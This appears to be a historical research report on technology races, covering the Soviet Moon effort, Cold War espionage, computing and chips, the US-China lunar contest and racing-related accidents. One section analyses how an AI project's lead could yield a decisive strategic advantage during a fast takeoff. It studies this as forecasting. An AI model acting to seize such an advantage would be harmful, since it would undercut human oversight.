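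The government issued a decree in May 1974 replacing the project's head with Glushko. RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* treats that decree as the effective end of the Soviet attempt to reach the Moon. Glushko stopped work on the N1 at once, although two improved rockets were almost ready to fly.

Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that participants and journalists repeatedly blamed the failure on the quarrel between Korolev and Glushko. He also mentions gridlock among managers, technical limits and shortages, which had troubled the project from the beginning.

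The late start explains much of why the Soviet Union lost its lead, but perhaps not all of it. The N1 first flew about 55 months after the 1964 decree approving a Moon landing. If the government had approved a landing in May 1961 and the work had taken as long, the first flight would have come in December 1965. The rocket's four failed flights covered 45 months, so on the same schedule the fourth failure would have come in September 1969, two months after Americans walked on the Moon. More money and earlier ground tests could have shortened that schedule, but without them the Soviets might not have reached the Moon first even if they had started on the same day as the Americans.

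### Kennedy's offer to go together

Kennedy offered at least three times to end the race by making the Moon landing a joint project. He first proposed this to Khrushchev in Vienna, less than two weeks after announcing the goal. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", then insisted that disarmament had to come first. The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo* notes that Kennedy made a similar proposal to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in August 1963. He repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September.

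Kennedy's motives are still uncertain. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war a year earlier, and they had just agreed to limit nuclear tests. Apollo was also expensive. The Space Review quotes a November 1962 recording in which he told officials, "I'm not that interested in space". He supported the landing because it was a contest with the Soviet Union.

Some historians think Kennedy would have backed away from Apollo in a second term. Associated Press' *New tape* (2011) describes a recording that suggests otherwise. In it, Kennedy asks NASA's head, James Webb, whether the Moon landing could happen during a second term, and sounds deflated when Webb says no.

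Nobody in Washington knew whether the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell reported that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences preferred to send robots, partly because he saw no way to protect cosmonauts from solar radiation. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a copy of a NASA history, recounts that Dryden suspected a propaganda ploy. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon* reproduces an October statement in which Khrushchev said he had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. Within two weeks he insisted that he had not given up. Both statements were partly true, because Korolev's engineers were studying a landing but the government had not approved one.

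The offer lapsed for several reasons. The Soviet government never officially replied, and the Soviet press mostly ignored the speech. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been receptive, but his memoirs are almost the only evidence historians have for this. The Soviet missile forces opposed cooperation. Kennedy's assassination in November removed the American leader Khrushchev knew. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. President Johnson disliked the ban and renewed the offer through his ambassador to the United Nations, without result.

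A joint landing would also have been slow. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight, pointed out that his engineers already struggled to connect American rockets to American spacecraft. Frye expected combining the two countries' hardware to push the landing well into the 1970s and raise its cost.

The episode shows how much the American effort depended on a visible rival. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy told him, "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off". The pressure eased even without an agreement. Rumours that the Soviet Union had dropped out of the race helped members of Congress who wanted to cut spending, and NASA received $5.2 billion of the $5.7 billion it had requested for 1964. A House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting the budget to $4.2 billion.

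### After the landing

The United States won the race to the Moon in 1969 and then stopped paying for the rockets and missions that had won it. NASA's share of federal spending fell to about 1% by 1975. Production of the Saturn V had already ended when the agency cancelled the last three planned landings, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

The Soviet Union turned to space stations and launched the first one in April 1971. Its crews, and later Russia's, set the records for long flights. The two countries finally flew together in July 1975, when an Apollo capsule docked with a Soviet Soyuz in Earth orbit. After that, no American went into space for almost six years, until the first space shuttle flew in April 1981.

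The United States won the race to the Moon, but it later depended on Russia for almost nine years to launch its astronauts. When NASA retired the shuttle in July 2011, it had no other way to launch people. Until the company SpaceX flew its first crew in May 2020, NASA had to buy seats to the International Space Station on Russia's Soyuz, at up to about $90 million each. Korolev's bureau had originally designed Soyuz in the 1960s for flights around the Moon. The United States still led in other parts of spaceflight, such as probes to the outer planets.

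### The present contest with China

Three Americans and a Canadian flew around the Moon in April 2026 on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first people to go there since 1972. NASA (2026) plans to practise docking in Earth orbit in 2027 with test versions of two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin, and to land a crew on the Moon in 2028. NASA will not choose between the landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

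China wants to land two people on the Moon before 2030. Nautilus' *The U.S.‑China Moon Race Has Reached a Critical Stage* (2026) describes a plan that Chinese officials presented in November, which has three uncrewed tests before the crewed landing. They plan to test a new crew capsule in Earth orbit in early 2027, put a lander on the Moon in 2028, and rehearse docking in lunar orbit in 2029.

In late 2026 neither the United States nor China is clearly ahead, and neither has flown its lander to the Moon. SpaceX's lander will need several tanker flights to refuel it in orbit, and the company does not plan to demonstrate fuel transfer until early 2027. An explosion in May destroyed a Blue Origin rocket and badly damaged the company's only launch pad. According to Nautilus, the American landing date is more likely to slip than China's, though China has also delayed its capsule test by about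 a year. NDTV's *NASA Artemis-II Success Sharpens Focus On China's 2030 Crewed Landing Goal* (2026) quotes an American analyst, Clayton Swope, who finds it very plausible that China will meet its 2030 deadline.

NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, has described the American lead over China as long when judged by a past milestone but small when judged by present capability. Exame's *Nasa provoca China em disputa pela Lua* (2026) reports that he pointed out at a briefing in October that China first put a person into orbit in 2003, 41 years after the United States. But in *'I think we will prevail'* (2026), an interview with Space.com, he called the Chinese "very close" and contrasted them with the Soviet Union, which he thought had trailed in every field of technology. Despite its four-decade lag in putting a person into orbit, China plans to reach another milestone within about a year of the United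 States.

If the race between the United States and China were only about landing people on the Moon first, as the race was in 1969, it would already be over, because Americans have landed there six times. Both governments now want a permanent base near the Moon's south pole, which has ice but few good sites. Kang Guohua, a Chinese professor of aerospace engineering quoted by NDTV, thinks what matters is who can stay longer and do more. If he is right, landing first in 2028 or 2029 may settle little, as in 1969.

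Kennedy could also have picked a goal other than the Moon. Von Braun had warned him that the Soviet Union would probably win a race to build an orbiting laboratory, and it did launch the first space station. A follower with more resources than the leader can sometimes overcome the leader's head start by choosing a goal for which both sides have to start over. The Soviet Union also helped the United States by waiting three years to respond to the goal Kennedy set in 1961.

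## What makes a lead last or shrink?

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, although a war had just devastated the country. But it never caught up in computers, which it began building almost as early as the West. A team in Kyiv under Sergei Lebedev had the first Soviet electronic computer in regular use by the end of 1951, less than three years after Cambridge University ran the first practical computer that stored its own program. By 1967 the best Soviet machine, the BESM-6, could do about a million operations a second, while an American computer from 1964 could do about three million. The Soviet government then gave up on most of its own designs and ordered copies of the System/360, a family of compatible computers IBM had been delivering since 1965. The first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. In the late 1980s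 Americans had tens of millions of personal computers, while the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand at most.

The Soviet Union ran both efforts and stole from the leader in both, so Soviet talent or ruthlessness alone can't explain the difference. Two cases are too few to prove any theory of why leads last, but a good theory should fit both.

### What Klaus Fuchs gave away

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, settled in Britain in the 1930s and joined its atomic research in 1941. He then offered his help at the Soviet embassy in London. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), he always refused payment. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, and he gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

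He also warned them of a problem Soviet physicists could not yet have found themselves, because they had no plutonium to study. Some plutonium atoms split on their own and release neutrons. In a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, those neutrons would start the chain reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. So the Americans had designed a bomb that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, which brings the material together much faster.

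The first Soviet bomb was a copy of that design. Yuli Khariton, its chief designer, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own bomb but decided to start with a plan the Americans had already tested.

Most estimates say Fuchs saved the Soviet project between one and two years. Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range in November 1950, according to the newspaper story *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said "maybe one or two years at most", as an interviewer recalls in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years, and Shamberg found several Russian publications that estimate the American design saved one year.

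These people were not neutral, and Dean knew little about the Soviet programme. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that spies were really responsible for the bomb, and *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejected that claim on behalf of the physicists. But an American official and a Soviet physicist gave nearly the same figure, even though they had opposite reasons to distort it.

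If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American monopoly would have lasted five to six years without him, so he shortened it by a fifth to a third. That is a large effect for one person, but it explains little of the gap between the twenty years General Groves expected the monopoly to last and the four years it actually lasted. In 1946, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today. Without Fuchs, the first Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, within that range.

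The Soviet project could not use stolen material as fast as it arrived. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, feared that the material might be disinformation, so his physicists checked the American design with many experiments and calculations. He also had to hide the source. In seminars, he presented stolen ideas as promising lines of research, and his colleagues then worked on them independently (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

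The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which a bomb design could not provide. In Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Khariton had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town that year, and he later said Kurchatov estimated that it saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. By that estimate, this one lucky find saved about as much time as the lower estimates for Fuchs's spying.

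The Soviet hydrogen bomb offers something close to a controlled test of espionage. In April 1946 Edward Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos to review the American design. Fuchs attended (Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*) and passed what he knew to Moscow in 1948. The Soviet government set up two groups to study hydrogen bombs. According to Holloway, the group under Yakov Zeldovich received the stolen material and the group under Igor Tamm did not. Andrei Sakharov, in Tamm's group, came up with the layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Espionage could give the Soviet Union only what the Americans had, and the design Fuchs had described turned out not to work.

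Soviet spies also stole a great deal of computer technology. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents about the theft of Western technology, and computers and chips were among the main targets. The theft did not close the gap. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that the habit of copying helped keep the Soviet Union behind.

Espionage shrinks a lead much more when the technology has stopped improving. A copied bomb destroys a city just as well as the original, however old the design is, but a copied computer has to compete with whatever the leader is selling when the copy is ready. If computers double in speed every two years and a copy takes seven years to produce, the copy will be about eleven times slower than the leader's new machines.

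### Proof that it works, and published science

In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow did not act on it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, but as late as May 1945 its leaders were asking him for only about 400 more people. He turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By then Soviet officials had held stolen information for 46 months, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb 48 months after that.

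Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that Hiroshima proved an atomic bomb could be built. That knowledge can matter more than any blueprint, because it changes what a government will pay. Suppose a weapon is worth 30 to a government and the project costs 10. If ministers think it has a one in five chance of working, the expected return is 6, which is less than the cost, so they refuse. Once somebody else has built the weapon, they think their own project is much more likely to succeed and approve the money.

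This explanation has a weakness, because Hiroshima also gave Stalin a new motive, since a rival now had the weapon. Soviet behaviour over the hydrogen bomb suggests that the motive alone could be enough. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended building one, and Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would try. This was evidence that the Americans were racing, but not proof that such a bomb could work, as American scientists did not yet know how to make one. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within about four weeks.

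The US Army showed its electronic computer ENIAC to the press in February 1946, so Soviet engineers knew from the beginning that such machines worked. Knowing this made no lasting difference to the US lead, because they struggled to make thousands of reliable machines and then do it again every few years.

Published science helped the Soviet bomb project before any spy did. The physicist Rudolf Peierls published a paper on how to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction. He wrote in his memoirs that he had wondered whether to publish it. He and Otto Frisch used the method in a memorandum that persuaded the British government to investigate a bomb. The Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton used the same paper to calculate in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium.

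Secrecy can also alert a rival to the research it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. In August 1945 the US government itself published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, and a Russian translation soon followed.

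Computer science was even more open, and IBM's manuals described the System/360 in enough detail for other companies to build compatible machines. Yet the American lead in computers did not disappear sooner than the lead in bombs, so open publication alone is not enough to erase a lead. Publication helps a follower only if the follower's engineers and factories can use the published information.

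### Leapfrogging

A leader can also fall behind because its old technology works too well. The economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon published a model of this in 1993. In their model, a new method starts out worse than the leader's well-practised old one but improves with experience, and experience with the old method does not help with the new one.

Suppose workers in the leading country earn $20 an hour and make ten units an hour by the old method, at $2 each. A new method initially yields only six units an hour, which would raise the cost to $3.33, so the leader's firms ignore it. Workers in a follower country earn $9 an hour and make four units an hour by the old method, at $2.25 each. The new method lets them make six, at $1.50 each, so the follower's firms adopt it and undercut the leader. If experience later raises their output to fifteen units an hour, their cost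 falls to 60 cents, while the leader's firms would still make only six units an hour when they first switched.

The model assumes that experience spreads through a whole industry, so no single firm gains by accepting early losses. But a large firm or a government can accept them, so old investments don't have to slow a leader down. IBM spent about $5 billion developing the System/360, which made the company's earlier computers obsolete. Britain made its own battle fleet, the world's largest, obsolete when it built HMS Dreadnought.

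Neither Soviet case fits the model well. The Soviet Union had few old computers to protect, so it should have been free to leap ahead, but it chose to copy a design that was already several years old. It also followed the American route to the bomb, building the same kinds of plants.

Memory chips are a better test. The American company Intel launched the first successful dynamic memory chip in 1970, and American firms dominated the market for the rest of the decade. Japanese firms overtook them in the early 1980s and had roughly three-quarters of world sales a few years later. Intel stopped making memory chips in 1985. The Japanese firms had cheap capital and some government support for research, and their chips broke down far less often. But they did not leapfrog in the model's sense, because they made better versions of the same kind of chip the Americans made.

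The Japanese chipmakers' own decline fits the model more closely. They had learned to build very durable chips for large computers, but in the 1990s most demand came from makers of personal computers, who wanted cheap chips that needed to last only a few years. Samsung, in South Korea, became the largest producer, and Micron was soon the only big American one left. The United States regained first place in total chip sales in 1993 by leading in other kinds of chip, mainly microprocessors and new designs. Kennedy had similarly picked a goal for which the Soviet head start mattered less.

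In *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, Mazarr (2026) argues that mature technologies favour a capable follower. Solar cells and batteries rest on science that is decades old and widely available, so a country can take the lead by improving them gradually and manufacturing them cheaply. He thinks this has helped China, which has almost a third of the world's manufacturing output. If scientific progress is slowing, as many observers believe, that also helps China.

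Mazarr proposes that the United States and its allies spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of technologies, such as small nuclear reactors and fusion, instead of fighting for the current solar or battery market. But China could take over manufacturing of the new technologies too. It now makes most solar cells, although American researchers invented the modern solar cell in 1954.

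### Complexity and know-how that nobody writes down

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the nineteenth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The parts affect one another, so a small error in one can ruin the whole aircraft. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. A country that steals the drawings of a jet engine therefore still lacks the experience needed to cast its blades.

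Germany took about three years to imitate the British dreadnought. Gilli and Gilli compared this with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They stressed that China had great difficulty building a good enough engine, even though its hackers had stolen data on American aircraft.

The Soviet bomb project ran into the same problem with enriched uranium. Engineers built a plant in the Urals with about 7,000 machines that gradually enriched uranium gas, a method the Americans had already used on a large scale. Shamberg recounts that in 1948 machines kept breaking down and so much gas decomposed that almost no highly enriched uranium reached the end of the process. German specialists visited for a couple of days but could not help. Beria gave the staff three months and warned them to prepare for prison. They reached 75% purity but needed 94%, so they had to finish the enrichment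 at another plant with a 6,000-ton electromagnet.

The United States had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in 1945. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union had none until 1951. The Soviet Union therefore lagged by about six years in enriching uranium, which depended heavily on industrial know-how, compared with four years for the bomb itself. In computers, such know-how mattered at every stage of production, from growing pure silicon to testing finished chips, and the required standard rose with each generation.

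The best argument against Gilli and Gilli is that complexity slows the leader down too. The US Air Force took about 24 years to go from first requiring the F-22 to fielding it. China fielded its own stealth fighter, the J-20, about 12 years later. That was longer than rivals took to match the dreadnought, but only about half as long as the F-22 took. Engineers also have better tools than they had in 1906, including computer simulation. If tools improve as fast as weapons grow more complex, a higher component count does not show that copying has become harder.

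### Money and organisation

In his theory of "adoption capacity", published in a 2010 book, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. An expensive innovation that needs little reorganisation spreads to any rich state that wants it, but one that needs a lot of reorganisation can stay with its first users for decades. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated large ones well.

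The atomic bomb was extremely expensive, but a dictatorship could pay for it by taking resources from everything else. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. A single committee ran the project, and the state was its only customer. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on it. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 mined or looked for it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

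Computers required less money at any one time but far more reorganisation. Soviet ministries built machines that could not run each other's programs. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so stopping a line to install a computer could reduce their income. Viktor Glushkov, a leading computer scientist, proposed a national network to manage the economy. Rival ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership refused to fund the full plan. Western export controls made all of this harder, so organisation is only part of the explanation.

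Horowitz's theory fits both Soviet cases, but it is hard to tell in advance how much reorganisation a technology will need or how much a country can manage. After a country has failed, an observer can easily conclude that its organisations were too rigid. An outsider judging the Soviet Union in early 1945, when its bomb project employed perhaps a thousand people, would have had little reason to rate its capacity highly.

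### Wide adoption across the economy

Most of these explanations concern who has a technology, but Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, is more concerned with who uses it. He thinks general-purpose technologies matter more than new, fast-growing industries, and that the gains go to the country that spreads these technologies through the most industries, wherever they were invented. This challenges a common view among scholars that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and taking their monopoly profits before others learn to copy them.

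The two accounts disagree about when the big gains come. If monopoly profits drive a country's rise, the gains come early, while the technology is new. Ding expects them late. Industry had a practical electric dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not noticeably raise overall productivity until about fifty years later, because factories first had to change how they worked and thousands of people had to learn electrical engineering. Ding therefore puts more emphasis on schools and technical associations that train ordinary engineers than on famous inventors and research laboratories.

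Ding tests his theory on three periods. Britain became the leading economy between 1780 and 1840, which he attributes partly to its many skilled mechanics. France had access to similar machines but had too few people who could maintain and adapt them. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, although Germany dominated the new chemical industry. Between 1960 and 2000 Japan challenged the United States and took the lead in products such as memory chips, but it did not overtake the American economy. Ding considers the growth of American computer science an important reason for this. He considers these periods hard tests because earlier scholars had used them to support the rival view.

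Soviet computing fits Ding's theory well. The Soviet Union trained excellent mathematicians and built some good machines, but few people outside the armed forces and research institutes used them. In the United States, banks, airlines and eventually households bought computers, and their money paid for the next generation of machines. Wide use therefore also helped the United States keep its lead in invention. The theory hardly applies to the atomic bomb, because the bomb needed only one user.

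Critics can argue that wide adoption may be a result of economic leadership rather than its cause, since rich and productive countries can afford to train many engineers and replace old equipment. The United States in 1900 also had a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials. Three cases are too few to separate these causes easily. Even if Ding is right, his mechanism works over decades, so it would not reassure a government that fears a decisive strategic advantage within a few years.

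### Leads in months and leads in ideas

A one-month lead does not stay one month if the pace of progress changes, although this report has so far assumed that it does. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a well-documented mistake on this point.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He guessed that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, he reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough. A project could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries private while using others'. He put the chance that some AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

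*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later withdrew the argument, which had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay a year ahead.

To see the difference, suppose that the leader is 12 units ahead, where one unit is the progress a project makes in one month at today's pace. The table shows the position one year after a fourfold speed-up begins.

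| Who speeds up | Leader's advantage | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 units | 12 months |
| Both at once, through shared progress | 12 units | 3 months |
| Each project when its own work reaches the same level | 48 units | 12 months |
| Only the leader | 48 units | 48 months |

If progress is shared, the leader stays the same number of units ahead, but the follower now covers 12 units in three months. If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows by three units every month.

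When both projects keep their ideas private, the leader's advantage quadruples in units of progress but remains 12 months. The leader speeds up now, and the follower does the same a year later, when it reaches the level at which the leader started to accelerate. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars joining a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point the same number of seconds after the first.

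The best way to measure a lead depends on what the leader wants to do. A leader that hopes to overpower its rival needs a large gap in capability, so a lead of 48 units is far more useful than one of 12. A leader that wants to stop and test its systems needs time, and in the shared case it has only three months.

Real projects would probably share some ideas and keep others. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public ideas, and the follower relies entirely on those, the leader moves at four units a month and the follower at 3.6. The follower's lag drops from 12 months to a little over three as soon as the speed-up begins, then takes six and a half years to return to 12. If the public share is 70%, the lag drops to just over four months and returns to 12 after a year and a half. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting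 several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. If rivals sped up by the same factor, today's 12-month lead would shrink to four months in a threefold speed-up and to about five weeks in a tenfold one.

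The biggest uncertainty is how much of the progress would stay private. Kokotajlo argued in his original post that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at their old pace. Suppose that a follower needs six months to steal a design and put it to use. If research continues at today's pace, the design will be six months out of date by then, but if research is four times faster, the design will be behind by 24 months of progress at today's pace. Soviet engineers had the same trouble with their copies of IBM's computers. But AI might also speed up hacking and copying, in which case more of the leader's private ideas would become shared and its lead in months would shrink again.

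## Did racing make past programmes less safe?

Racing probably contributed to several of the worst accidents in missile, space and nuclear programmes, but the evidence is much better for some than for others. To blame a race for an accident, a historian has to show that rivalry produced a deadline, that somebody skipped a safeguard to meet it, and that the safeguard would have prevented the harm. Official inquiries usually explain the technical fault well but say little about the rivalry. The governments and agencies that set the deadlines also appointed most of the investigators.

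### Rockets and spacecraft

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that needed much less preparation than its existing ones. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, hoped to fly it by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the crew fuelled the rocket on 23 October, and an electrical fault then burst the seals that kept its corrosive propellants out of the engine pipes. After that, the rocket could stand fuelled for two days at most. Managers rejected a proposal to drain it and take it off the pad, and by some accounts Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance to do such things.

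Safety rules required everyone without an essential job to leave the pad once the rocket was fuelled. About 150 people stayed, and the next day the chief of the test range had a chair brought for Nedelin, who sat within 20 metres of the rocket. Technicians were running several checks at once with the batteries already on. Someone reset a switch that controlled the sequence of operations, and as it turned back to zero it started the second-stage engine, directly above the full tanks of the first stage. About 250 people were nearby. Official records list 92 dead, including Nedelin, though Russian sources disagree about the total.

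Clearing the pad would have saved most of those who died. The pressure to launch is well documented. Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin that day asking when the missile would fly. The investigating commission blamed the design of the control system and overconfident managers, and did not mention the deadline. It recommended repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days so that tests could resume in November.

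It is less clear how much of this was due to the race. Rivalry with the United States explains why Khrushchev wanted the missile, but the target date was a Soviet holiday. Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) hypothesise in *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* that the main cause was poor safety management, which they trace to Soviet culture and politics.

The Apollo 1 fire killed the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on 27 January 1967. They were rehearsing on the ground for the first crewed Apollo flight, due the following month. Their cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many of the materials in it burned easily. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure from the fire held it shut.

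In *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, NASA's Apollo 204 Review Board thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire but could not be certain. It found that nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or rescue team was standing by. It also found signs of haste. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before the test. But the board concluded that the late revisions had not contributed to the accident, and it did not name the schedule or the race as a cause.

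Complacency explains much of the Apollo fire. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) concluded that years of success with pure oxygen in earlier spacecraft had made NASA overconfident. Some of the dangerous features were also chosen for safety reasons. Engineers had rejected a quick-opening hatch, for example, because it might open by accident in space. A few days after the fire, two airmen died in another oxygen fire at an Air Force base in Texas that was not working to the Moon deadline.

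The best evidence that the schedule made Apollo less safe comes from NASA's head, James Webb. He told the senators in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge NASA had already had at the time of the fire, "but which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible materials. Apollo Explorer's copy of the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo* records that in September 1966 a General Electric executive had warned the spacecraft's manager about fires on the ground. The schedule made the materials harder to remove, and NASA was complacent about the need to remove them. It might have removed them if there had been no deadline, but nothing in the inquiries shows that it would have.

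In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, blamed the American deaths on haste and claimed that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. About six weeks later Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed flight of the new Soyuz spacecraft. All three earlier uncrewed tests had failed, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. The first spacecraft could not orient itself for its return and was lost, the second never left the ground and its rocket wrecked the launch pad, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield. By then no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini crews, and May Day was approaching. Soviet officials decided to launch two crewed ships and dock them instead of taking the obvious next step of another uncrewed test.

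Komarov's main parachute jammed in its container, and his reserve parachute tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one. The official inquiry found that the difference in air pressure between the cabin and the open container had squeezed the container and trapped the main parachute. None of the three test flights could have revealed this, because the first two spacecraft never got as far as opening a parachute at high altitude, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. One more test with an intact spacecraft might have exposed the fault with nobody aboard, although four drop tests had missed it.

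The Space Review also reports an unofficial explanation, that factory workers had baked the heat shield without covering the parachute containers, which left the containers' inner walls rough and sticky. Both explanations also apply to the second Soyuz, so if Komarov's ship had worked well enough in orbit for the second launch to go ahead, all four cosmonauts would probably have died.

Of these three accidents, Soyuz 1 has the clearest link to the race. Officials skipped an uncrewed test because they wanted to answer American successes, and that test would have used the parachute system that failed. At least three senior people had objected to the launch, but none had thought of the parachute. Vasily Mishin, who ran the design bureau, later complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had caused any errors. He had recommended the flight, so he had a reason to deny it.

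### Reactors and bomb material

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The United States already had one, the USS George Washington, which entered service in December 1959, and the Soviet navy wanted its own quickly. On 4 July 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, a pipe in its reactor cooling system failed. The submarine had no working backup system to cool the reactor, so the crew welded one together from spare pipes. Some of the men worked beside the reactor without proper protection. Eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within three weeks, and others died later.

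Her captain, Nikolai Zateyev, blamed rushed construction. The official explanation was that a drop of molten metal had landed on an unprotected pipe during welding and weakened it. A retired Soviet admiral, Nikolai Mormul, blamed a botched test that had put twice the permitted pressure through the pipes. Haste could explain either mistake, but so could simple carelessness. The missing backup is better evidence of haste, since a navy willing to wait could have installed one. Much of this account rests on what participants said decades later, because the Soviet government kept the accident secret.

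In 1957, Britain was a distant third in the race for a hydrogen bomb. Its government wanted to test one before an international agreement banned testing, and to persuade the United States to resume nuclear cooperation. Two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, made material for the bomb. Engineers had designed them to make plutonium, but to raise output, managers added cartridges for making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in bombs. They also reduced the amount of metal separating the uranium fuel from the air blowing through the reactors.

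The graphite in these reactors stored energy as neutrons knocked its atoms out of place, so the operators had to heat it from time to time to release that energy safely. During one such release in October 1957, part of the core caught fire and burned for about two days before the staff flooded it with water. William Penney, who led Britain's bomb project, chaired the official inquiry. Its members thought the operators had applied a second burst of heat too soon and too fast. The operators had no full manual for the procedure, and their thermometers were not in the hottest parts of the core.

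Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, described an organisation with too few staff and too many urgent orders. Military demand is strongly linked to the accident because it changed what was inside the reactor, but its contribution to the heating error is harder to establish. Later estimates put the eventual number of extra cancers at around 240, though nobody can identify the individual cases.

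The harm would have been greater without the filters on the reactors' chimneys, a safety measure the programme had accepted despite the hurry. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them when construction was already well under way. They were so expensive and awkward to add that people at the site called them "Cockcroft's Follies". During the fire they trapped much of the radioactive dust, though a good deal of the iodine escaped.

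### Mayak and Hanford

Mayak, in the Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and Hanford, in Washington State, had made plutonium for the United States. Both began with roughly the same safety limit of one millisievert of radiation a day, or about 300 in a working year. (Many countries now limit nuclear workers to an average of 20 a year.) The doses people received at the two sites were very different.

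| External radiation dose | Mayak | Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| Average in a bad early year | about 940 millisieverts (reactor, 1949); about 1,130 (plutonium separation plant, 1951) | under 10 millisieverts |
| Average over a worker's whole career | about 500 to 800 millisieverts | about 25 millisieverts |

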